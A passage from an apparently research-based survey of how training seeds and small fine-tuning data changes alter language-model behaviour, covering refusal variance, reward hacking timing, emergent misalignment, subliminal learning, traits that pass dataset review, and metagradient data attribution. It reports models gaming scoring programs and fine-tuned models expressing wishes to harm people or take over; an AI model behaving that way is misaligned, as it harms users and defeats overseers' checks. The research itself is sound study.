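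The two reruns correlated with each other at 0.851. Rounding alone produced nearly four-fifths of the drop in correlation that a completely new seed causes. In two further runs, Chang and colleagues kept only the starting weights or only the data order of an earlier run, and neither choice made the models detectably more alike.

This is strong evidence that pretraining amplifies tiny differences in a language model with a billion weights, as it did in the experiments that nudged weights at the start of training. The effect is still present in the model's refusals after safety training. Underspecification alone cannot explain it, because the two reruns saw the same batches in the same order. But the comparison covers only three runs from one seed, and it does not show whether the growth was exponential.

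#### The average refusal rate

The pretraining data had little influence on which prompts worked, but more on how many did. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rate to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%.

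A new post-training seed seems mainly to shift a model's rates on all prompts together, which changes the average but not the correlation between models across prompts. For example, if one model fulfils 10% of requests of one kind and 30% of another, and a second model fulfils 15% and 35%, their rates are perfectly correlated, although the second model is less safe. The results of Fraser and colleagues may be similar, since they also measured an average.

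These averages also test Jordan's argument. A single model's average typically lay 3.44 points from the mean for its pretraining data. If the models differed independently from prompt to prompt, the standard deviation of a model's average over 3,212 prompts could be at most 0.9 points. Safety behaviour therefore varies much more than Jordan's account of ordinary classifiers would allow, because a model that refuses less often on some prompts tends to refuse less often on many others. If the variance split above also applies here, the post-training seed alone contributes about two points.

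The automatic judge is the weakest part of the study, because it missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 53% by its labels, but fell to 28% after a check against human labels. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers, though, they also found that models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely than models from different runs. The largest models had only a billion weights, and all the models came from one family and had similar post-training.

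### Larger models

Repeating pretraining at a larger scale takes a lot of computing time. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models with 7 billion weights each that differed only in their starting weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each model took about 15,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten pretraining seeds at each of five smaller sizes, found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. Neither set of models was made to study refusals.

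Even a large model's score can change by several points when only the fine-tuning seed changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, and ran one configuration with three seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that they had tested.

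The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs, and scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek. This fits the account of underspecification, because the fine-tuning data made the intended language clear. It included 59,107 examples of reasoning, almost all written in Greek for this purpose. Three runs are too few to show how often a failure like the low-scoring run's occurs.

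Harmful behaviour can also depend on the seed in models of this size and above. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data can make it behave harmfully in many other areas, which is called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that three models of 30 to 671 billion weights showed emergent misalignment with one seed but did not clearly show it with the other.

### Reinforcement learning

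Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the model produces its own training data, two runs that differ slightly generate different answers and then learn from different data. This is another way small differences can grow.

Average scores have nevertheless been fairly stable in several experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results from three seeds for models trained to write code. The standard deviation of the score was at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and between 0.7 and 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three runs of a coding agent with 8 billion weights differed by about 2 points or less, even though their settings also differed slightly.

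How a model earns its score varies more. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of solving the task. It recorded the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers did this. For each of eight recipes, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights ten times and repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median steps differed by 23.5% on average. If the timing roughly follows a bell curve, the standard deviation between individual runs is about 40% of the typical value. One run therefore gives only a rough idea of when another will start reward hacking.

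For some measures, the seed can change the sign of the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. Three runs that rewarded accuracy gave results of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two reward schemes that the study compared.

However, differences on individual prompts are easy to overestimate. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on 1,023 mathematics problems, using five seeds. For each resulting model, they listed the problems it solved in at most 10% of 32 attempts. For two different seeds, about 25% of the problems on either list were missing from the other. But when they tested the same trained model twice, the figure was 20%, so about four-fifths of the apparent disagreement between seeds could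 have come from the limited number of attempts. Chang and colleagues' correction is meant to remove this kind of noise, but studies that compare single answers from each model usually don't correct for it.

### Which differences are large?

On ordinary tests, the average scores of successful runs usually differ by a point or two at most. The gaps tend to be larger when a run partly fails, as with the larger BERT and the Greek model, or when the test covers something that the training data didn't determine. The answers to individual prompts differ more, even when the averages agree. For refusals, the best evidence is that most of these differences come from the pretraining run, and few from the order of the fine-tuning data.

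McCoy and colleagues' results seem to contradict this last point, since all their models shared the same pretrained weights and still behaved very differently. Chang and colleagues also cite work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed more answers on ordinary tasks than a new pretraining seed did. One likely reason for the difference is that BERT fine-tuning starts with random weights in a new final layer, whereas Chang and colleagues' post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. Another is that Chang and colleagues' safety data contained many examples of refusing the kind of prompt they later tested, but the BERT training data rarely showed that swapping subject and object changes the meaning. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately.

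Pretraining influences a model's refusals, but fine-tuning also affects them, and its effect depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last part of their data. Under identical post-training, some branches lost more of their learned refusals than others. A fine-tuning recipe that preserves refusals in one pretrained model may therefore not do so in another with similar test scores.

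## When does a small change in fine-tuning data change behaviour a great deal?

Developers rarely retrain a model on exactly the same data. They correct some answers, drop a source or add examples of a new task, so the next model differs from the last in its data as well as its seed. Changing a tiny fraction of the dataset can greatly alter the model's behaviour. Whether this resembles sensitive dependence depends on how the change affects repeat runs.

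Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. A developer adds a few examples to the fine-tuning data and trains the model with ten different seeds. If all ten resulting models refuse about 50%, the examples have a strong but predictable effect, and testing one model is enough to discover it. If five models still refuse 90% and the other five refuse only 10%, the average is again 50%, but the effect depends on the seed, and testing one model has an even chance of missing the problem. Only the second case resembles sensitive dependence, because a change as trivial as the order of the examples changes how the model behaves.

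Let y(D, s) be the refusal rate after fine-tuning on dataset D with seed s, and let D′ be the dataset with the extra examples. The effect of the extra examples is strong if the average of y over many seeds changes a lot between D and D′. It is unpredictable if y(D′, s) varies widely with s, and by more than repeat runs on D vary. Comparing the two datasets seed by seed is not much use, because adding even one example usually changes the order of the rest, so runs with the same seed use different batches.

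### Effects that most runs share

In the best-known early result, the change in behaviour was predictable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and substantially weakened the model's refusals. As far as they knew, the dataset did not trigger OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. They concluded that the safety training of the time changed models only superficially.

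Fraser and colleagues summarise later work which found that a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset can weaken safety. Their own experiments showed that entirely harmless data can do so too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Fine-tuning on the lowest-rated answers made a model misaligned (harmful or hostile) on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on the highest-rated answers also did this, to a lesser degree.

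Changing the fine-tuning data from secure to insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and classified 7.5% of the insecure version's answers to the original study's eight questions as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure version.

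Some datasets change behaviour a great deal in every model tested. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly more misaligned. This is less surprising than misalignment from insecure code, because bad medical advice has more in common with test questions about harm.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict which prompts would produce the worst answers. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, for each test prompt and for the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt's activations were to the average for the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models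 without the fine-tuning. These figures probably overstate how well the method works for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation.

A predictable effect can still depend on features of the data that look unimportant. When Li and colleagues recast advice as code, or code as advice, and kept the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model with 14 billion weights by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, then fine-tuned it on good advice. It recovered after only 40 examples, and stayed aligned even when they fine-tuned it on the risky advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice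 could misalign the model again. Anyone reviewing such a dataset for harmful content would have had no reason to check the length of the answers. Rao and colleagues tested only one model.

### Insecure code and the seed

Insecure code gives less uniform results than medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds. Another language model scored 720 sentence completions from each resulting model on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure version. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally aligned.

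| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (below 0.001) | +4.42 (below 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (below 0.001) | +1.21 (below 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (below 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (0.192) | +1.00 (below 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) |
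| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 (0.287) | +0.18 (0.387) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | +0.29 (0.289) | +0.24 (0.376) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 (0.274) | +0.28 (0.265) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 (0.732) | +0.35 (0.299) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 (0.151) | −0.48 (0.653) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.07 (0.853) | no data |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B show a clear effect with both seeds. With 23 tests, one or two p-values would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Six increases, presumably the six with p-values below 0.001, remain significant after Schreiber and Goldstein correct for this.

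The three models with a significant increase under only one seed may not show a real difference between seeds, because a significant result and a non-significant one can be close together. Llama-3.1-70B missed the significance threshold by only 0.001 with its first seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply that the gap of 0.95 between the two seeds has a standard error of about 1.4, so it could easily be noise.

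Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the model most likely to show a real difference between seeds. Insecure code made it slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, and a p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after the correction. The gap between the two results, 0.70, is about 2.8 times its standard error, and a gap that large occurs by chance in about one in 200 comparisons. Since the table contains eleven such pairs, the chance that at least one shows a gap this unusual is about 5%. Even if the reversal is real, both shifts are small on a ten-point scale. The table establishes that insecure code affects some models much more than others, but it is weak evidence that the seed determines whether a model becomes misaligned.

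The seed may also affect when misalignment appears. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 of about 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so a developer who stopped both runs at step 24 would have found significant misalignment in only one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the last such checkpoint was at step 8 with both seeds.

Zhang and colleagues used another method to look for divided outcomes and found none of any importance. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some falling smoothly and others repeatedly rising and falling. If training could reach substantially different solutions, one run might fit the financial data at least as well as another yet behave better on other questions. The largest such gap in behaviour was about 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but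 only about 1.5 to 4 points with sets of 200 and 320 questions, so most of the apparent difference came from using too few questions.

This is evidence against the idea that any change to training can greatly change a model's behaviour, but it has limits. Zhang and colleagues changed the schedule, not the seed or the data, and used one model and one dataset for this test. Their measure also leaves out pairs in which the better-behaved run had simply learned less of the financial data. Risky financial advice, like bad medical advice, causes misalignment very reliably, so runs that avoid misalignment may be more likely with a weaker dataset.

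### All-or-nothing learning

Sharp splits in outcome between seeds are easier to find in pretraining. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained networks of different sizes many times and tested them on longer inputs than those in training. None of the smallest networks could handle the longer inputs. Above a certain size, the results abruptly split into successes and failures, with few in between. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could easily misjudge the smallest size that can learn the skill.

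Behaviour can also change suddenly and unpredictably within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten sets of random starting weights at each of five sizes. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task. The models learned these useful abilities from scratch, so the results don't show how often fine-tuning for a harmful trait has similarly sudden and unpredictable effects.

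A simple threshold would be enough to produce such divisions. Suppose a dataset pushes a model towards a behaviour with average strength m, the seed adds a random amount with standard deviation σ, and the behaviour appears if the total exceeds a threshold c. The share of runs that acquire it is then

P = Φ((m − c)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is two standard deviations above the threshold, about 98% of runs acquire the behaviour. If m is two below, about 2% do, and if m equals c, half do. The same data can therefore have a predictable effect at one strength and leave the outcome to the seed at another. Nothing in this account requires training to amplify tiny differences. A developer could also make the outcome predictable by changing the data enough to move m away from c, which would not work if the outcomes were interwoven as finely as in a riddled basin.

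### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning allow a rough test of the threshold account. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output, even though the output has no visible connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, used a teacher with a strong preference for cats to generate lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on these lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

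According to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. A linear model with output θ · x suggests why. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gives the teacher its trait. One gradient step that brings the student's output on an input x closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

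η · (δ · x) · x.

The overlap of this step with δ is η(δ · x)², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input, however unrelated to the trait, therefore moves the student towards the trait or has no effect on the trait. If the student starts from different weights θ′, the step becomes η · ((θ + δ − θ′) · x) · x. The difference between the starting weights is usually much larger than δ, so the step can just as well move the student away from the trait. In a real network, this reasoning holds at best for small changes. In many experiments, the teacher gets its trait from an instruction instead of a change to its weights, so the argument is only an analogy for those experiments.

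If this is right, fine-tuning on the same lists of numbers could give a trait to one pretrained model but not to another with the same architecture.

Clarke and colleagues used a harmless trait, answering in German whenever the prompt contained a certain first name. In one series of experiments, they varied only the amount of data from the teacher. No run learned the trait with the smallest amount, and every run answered in German every time with the largest amounts. At one amount in between, three runs answered in German between 32% and 68% of the time by the end of training. In another series, close to the minimum that worked at all, the highest rates reached by three runs with the same settings were 30%, 0% and 0%. Each rate is based on 50 answers, so the difference is 15 German answers against none, far more than sampling noise could explain.

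The seed mattered most in the middle of the range and hardly at all at either end, as the threshold account predicts. If the outcome depended on ever finer details of each run, we might expect mixed results over a much wider range. However, there were only a few runs at each setting, and the trait is artificial.

The particular sample of data can also matter more than the training seed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher generate several datasets with the same instruction but different random seeds, and also varied the seed for training the students. Most of the variation in the students' preferences came from the dataset. The outcome therefore looks random to someone who knows only how the teacher generated the data, but it is fairly repeatable, and in that sense predictable, for someone who has the actual dataset.

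Subliminal learning is also sensitive to training settings. LoRA has a setting called rank that determines how many weights it adds to the model. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned cats in 39% of its answers at rank 8 but only 1.4% at rank 128, compared with 9.5% before fine-tuning. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. Clarke and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared later in training. They also found that the German trait did not transfer with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, whereas Nief and colleagues found that the optimiser made little difference. The two groups used different traits and mostly different models, so both findings may be correct in their own experiments.

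### Why the effects of examples do not add up

If every example had a fixed effect, a reviewer could check a dataset piece by piece and add up the results. Methods that estimate the effect of each example would then be much easier to build. But even two steps of plain gradient descent do not add up exactly. If a program takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, the weights change by approximately

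−η · (g_A + g_B) + η² · H_B · g_A,

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights and H_B is the curvature of the loss on B. The last term arises because A has already moved the weights by the time the program computes the gradient for B. For one pair of steps it is tiny, but a run contains a great many pairs. The model's behaviour can also change abruptly as the weights change, and then two small pushes that do nothing separately can together cross a threshold.

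Clarke and colleagues found an extreme case. Fine-tuning a model on examples from the German-speaking teacher had no effect, and neither did fine-tuning it on clean examples, which came from the original model and had no connection with German. But after fine-tuning on both together, the model answered in German to up to 72% of prompts with the chosen name and to none without it. Longer training did not explain this, because the same number of steps on the teacher's examples alone produced no German answers. In earlier studies, adding clean data had weakened such effects, made little difference or confined the behaviour to certain prompts.

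A small linear model shows how harmless data can do this. The strength of the trait is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ represents the task (continuing a list of numbers) and x₂ the name in the prompt. The teacher's examples always contain both. Suppose the task is more prominent, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the target strength for these examples is 1. Gradient descent from zero then ends at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, because the weight on the larger feature changes more. An ordinary question that contains the name but not the task produces a strength of only 0.1, so the trait hardly shows.

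The clean examples contain the task without the name (x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0), and their target strength is 0. The only weights that fit both kinds of example are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the name alone now produces the full strength of 1. The clean examples rule out the task as the explanation for the trait, which leaves only the name. Training on the clean examples alone would have left both weights at zero.

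Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a regression model that works on the same principle. The model reproduces the general shape of the results and fits their finding that unrelated clean data did not bring out the German trait. It does not explain why the optimiser matters, or why enough of the teacher's data can transfer the trait without any clean data.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In an image classifier, adding correctly labelled images raised the rate of a planted error from 9.8% to 60.5%, averaged over 20 runs. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on examples of cheating at tasks, each paired with an instruction that asked for this behaviour. When the same instruction came before unrelated questions, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 6.7% after fine-tuning on the cheating examples alone, and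 15.7% when clean examples were added. With an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

### What approving a dataset leaves open

A reviewer can check a dataset by reading it or by fine-tuning a test model on it. Reading does not protect against subliminal learning, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) raises the concern that seemingly harmless data may pass any check of what they mean. Data with good answers can also cause misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports changes after fine-tuning that were consistent across four models and three tasks, regardless of where the researchers set the threshold between aligned and misaligned answers.

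Fine-tuning a test model is more informative, but the result holds only for the combination of pretrained model, other data and training settings that the reviewer tried. If a reviewer had tested Clarke and colleagues' two sets of examples separately, both would have passed. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a developer could combine two such sets by accident when training one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger, and the outputs of the others would be the clean data. Near a threshold, even a test of the right combination may not predict how a model trained with another random seed will behave.

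The test also has to include the circumstances in which the behaviour appears. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned models on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a fixed system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation). Up to 97.9% of the answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same system prompt, but fewer than 1% did when it used another common one, which was less than before fine-tuning.

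Even a test under the right circumstances can give very different results depending on the questions. For GPT-4o, the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions was 32 points out of 100 when Schreiber and Goldstein asked about the model's wishes, but only 2 points when the user complained about a husband. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen for interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Two runs on an approved dataset could therefore have the same misalignment score and still pose different risks.

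## Can the behaviour of a particular run be predicted before it is trained?

A developer might want to forecast the outcome of one run with a particular seed, or the distribution of outcomes over all seeds. Meteorologists make a similar distinction between weather and climate. Whether it will rain on Thursday depends on the state of the atmosphere today, so *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* calls this kind of forecast an initial-condition problem. How warm the 2080s will be depends mainly on greenhouse gases and very little on today's weather.

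A long-range forecast can succeed even when individual days can't be forecast. *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) simulated the climate up to 2100 thirty times with the same model and the same greenhouse gas concentrations. Nearly all the runs differed only in their air temperatures at the start of 1920, by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees. Within weeks, the simulated weather was unrelated to its starting state. Yet the world warmed by about 5 degrees in every run, and the runs differed by only about 0.4 degrees.

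### How weather centres forecast uncertainty

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) starts 51 forecasts twice a day, according to its *IFS Documentation* (2026). Each covers 15 days, and 50 of them start from slightly altered states. A state consists of about a billion numbers, so 50 random changes could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow fastest. If the forecasts stayed close together, the weather might be predictable, or the changes might have missed those directions.

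ECMWF therefore combines two kinds of change to the starting state of its forecasts. It adds noise to the observations before estimating the current state of the atmosphere, to reflect measurement error, and it uses a linear approximation of the weather model to calculate which small changes will grow most over the next 48 hours. During the forecast, it randomly varies uncertain parts of the physics, such as cloud formation. It also runs the same model on dates from the past 20 years and uses the results to calibrate its forecasts.

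Repeat runs of a training recipe are like an ensemble of weather forecasts, and their spread estimates how uncertain the next run is. Climate is a closer comparison than weather, with the recipe corresponding to greenhouse gas levels and the seed to starting temperatures. Forecasters also look for the small initial changes that grow fastest by multiplying the Jacobians of successive time steps, and training has a counterpart in the product of the Jacobians of successive training steps.

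Weather forecasts are useful only because a computer can simulate 15 days of weather in much less than 15 days. Kay and colleagues simulated 180 years in about three weeks per run. Training is already a computation, and no set of physical laws would give the same result with less computation. A developer can simulate a run exactly only by carrying it out, which produces the model itself.

A useful forecast therefore has to take less computation than training the model in full. Researchers have tried to calculate how a finished run would have turned out with different data, and to predict a run's outcome from its dataset or its first few training steps.

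### Influence functions

Data attribution tries to calculate how a model would change if a training example were removed, without training it again. The classical method is the influence function, which comes from statistics. Let θ* be the trained weights, N the number of examples, H the Hessian of the average loss, and g(z) the gradient of the loss on example z at θ*. The weights without z are then approximately

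θ* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · g(z),

and the loss on a test example changes by approximately

(1/N) · g(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z).

At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Removing z upsets this balance by g(z)/N, and the weights move until the gradients cancel again. Suppose a single weight w has to fit 100 numbers with a mean of 3, and the loss on each number x is (w − x)²/2. The best w is the mean, 3. If one of the numbers is 13, its gradient is 3 − 13 = −10, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing it will move w to 3 − 10/100 = 2.9. The actual mean of the other 99 numbers is 2.899.

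The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that removing one example changes little. Two of the earlier toy losses break these assumptions. The loss (w² − 1)² has two minima, and the formula applies only near the one the run reached. For (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², the curvature is zero in one direction, so H has no inverse. In practice, researchers add a small constant to all the curvatures, which is called damping.

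In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the influence-function formula's predictions with the results of retraining. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on the worst-classified test image was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights, but 0.22 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet it was below 0.15. Retraining was also an unreliable standard on ImageNet, because two more passes through the full dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

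Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch mainly to three causes. The formula describes a model that continues from its trained weights, whereas retraining usually starts again from random ones. Damping keeps the predicted weights close to the old ones. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining from the old weights also includes the effect of longer training. In most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and from inverting H were at least ten times smaller.

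Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate how a trained model would change if one example were removed while the model stayed close to its current weights and predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for language models. Influence functions can help to find mislabelled examples, but developers cannot use them to predict what a new run on the corrected data will produce.

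### Calculating through the whole run

Another approach follows the influence of an example through every step of training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the rule for plain gradient descent. Let r(t) be the rate at which the weights at step t change as example z counts for less in the loss. Then

r(t+1) = J(t) · r(t) + (η/B) · g(z),

where B is the number of examples in a batch, and the last term applies only when z is in the current batch. This has the same form as the earlier equation for the gap between two runs with different batches, with a push each time z appears. The method does not require a single minimum or a finished descent. In a chaotic run, however, r would grow exponentially, and the estimate would be useless for all but the tiniest changes to the data.

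The rule above gives the effect of one example on all the weights, while working backwards from the end of the run gives the effect of every example on one measurement, such as the loss on a test question. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call this a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training.

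The backward calculation needs the state of the run at every step, in reverse order, but storing them all would take too much memory. REPLAY, the algorithm Engstrom and colleagues developed, divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It repeats the training within a segment when it needs the states in between, and divides long segments again in the same way. For T steps, this takes about 1 + log T / log k passes through training and space for roughly k · log T / log k states. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, this takes four passes and about 30 saved states instead of 1,000. The training must be deterministic, or the repeated segments would not match the original run.

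### Metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients for ordinary training recipes were often infinite and generally of little use. They attribute this to how the outcome depends on the data. If small changes in the data make the result jump around, its slope at one point can't be used to predict the result at a nearby point.

A training recipe is called metasmooth if its result changes steadily with the data. Measuring this takes three training runs with the same random choices: one on the original data, one on data changed slightly in a random direction, and one on data changed twice as far in that direction. Each weight counts as +1 if it moved the same way between the first and second models as between the second and third, and −1 if it didn't. The score is the average, with weights that moved further counting for more. A score of 1 means every weight kept moving in the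 same direction. If the three models were as unrelated as runs with different seeds, the score would be about zero.

Engstrom and colleagues used this score to compare versions of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The ordinary versions were not metasmooth. They improved the score by widening the network, scaling down its final output, and moving a normalisation step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a standard range) from after each activation function to before it.

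The most accurate versions were not always smooth, but the smoothest were nearly as accurate. This is some evidence against the trade-off that Ly and Gong conjecture, or at least against the idea that reproducibility requires giving up much accuracy. It comes from only one kind of network and one random direction for each version.

Metagradients of smooth training recipes contain information about the effects of training data. Engstrom and colleagues used them to corrupt a small part of the CIFAR-10 training images, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had lowered it only to 91%.

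### Predicting changes to one fixed run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses metagradients to predict what a particular run would have produced without some of its training data. It fixes the seed and all other random choices, so the remaining examples keep their places in the batches. It calculates the derivative of one measurement of the trained model with respect to each example's weight in training, then predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their separate estimated effects.

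To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the data, trained again with the same seed, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the predicted ones. They used three models:

- For ResNet-9, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.96 when they removed 1% of the data. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25.
- For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, they fine-tuned with LoRA on nearly 300,000 instruction examples. The correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.
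- For GPT-2, with 125 million weights, they fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia. The predictions were again nearly perfect when they removed only a little data.

The predicted losses were also close to the actual ones in absolute terms. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line estimate gets worse further from the original dataset.

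For each measurement it predicts, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model, which was about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for ResNet-9. Separate predictions for the 3,212 prompts that Chang and colleagues used would take about 10,000 to 16,000 times as much compute as one training run. A developer who needed only the average loss over all the prompts could treat it as a single measurement. The measurement also has to vary smoothly with the weights, so MAGIC can predict the loss on a refusal more directly than whether the model will refuse.

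MAGIC also cannot forecast a run with a new seed, because it starts from a finished run and predicts variations on it. These predictions can help answer questions such as whether a particular source of data caused a bad answer.

### What a successful linear estimate says about chaos

If training had amplified errors exponentially throughout, these predictions should have failed. The ResNet-9 run had 600 steps of 1,000 images, so dropping 1% of the data removed about ten images from each batch. A Lyapunov exponent of only 0.02 per step would enlarge an early disturbance about 160,000-fold by the end of the run. A linear estimate would then predict enormous changes in the loss, while the actual changes would level off as the runs became unrelated. The close match means that disturbances of this size did not grow much in the directions that affected the measured losses.

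The results for GPT-2 and Gemma-2B are among the best evidence that fine-tuning a language model need not be chaotic. However, Ilyas and Engstrom chose their training settings to be smooth. For the language models, they added a constant to a formula in the Adam optimiser, mainly to stop the metagradients from becoming huge. They also report that starting the calculation after a few hundred steps of ordinary training is enough to make a recipe smooth. This fits the short unstable phase that Kwok and colleagues found at the start of training, and suggests that pretrained models are easier to predict.

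If the response were linear, the final distance between the weights would be proportional to the nudge, but in Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuning of ResNet-50, the size of the nudge hardly affected that distance. The different settings may explain the conflict, or the weights may have drifted apart in directions that hardly affect the loss. Testing both on the same run would help to decide between these explanations. Even if the loss changes smoothly, the model's answers may not be stable.

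### Predicting the spread over seeds

If the seed of a new run is unknown, no method can predict its exact result from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom express this by splitting the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

(forecast − average over seeds)² + variance over seeds.

A better forecast can reduce only the first part. If refusal rates after fine-tuning have a standard deviation of five points across seeds, even a perfect forecast of the average will typically miss an individual run by about five points.

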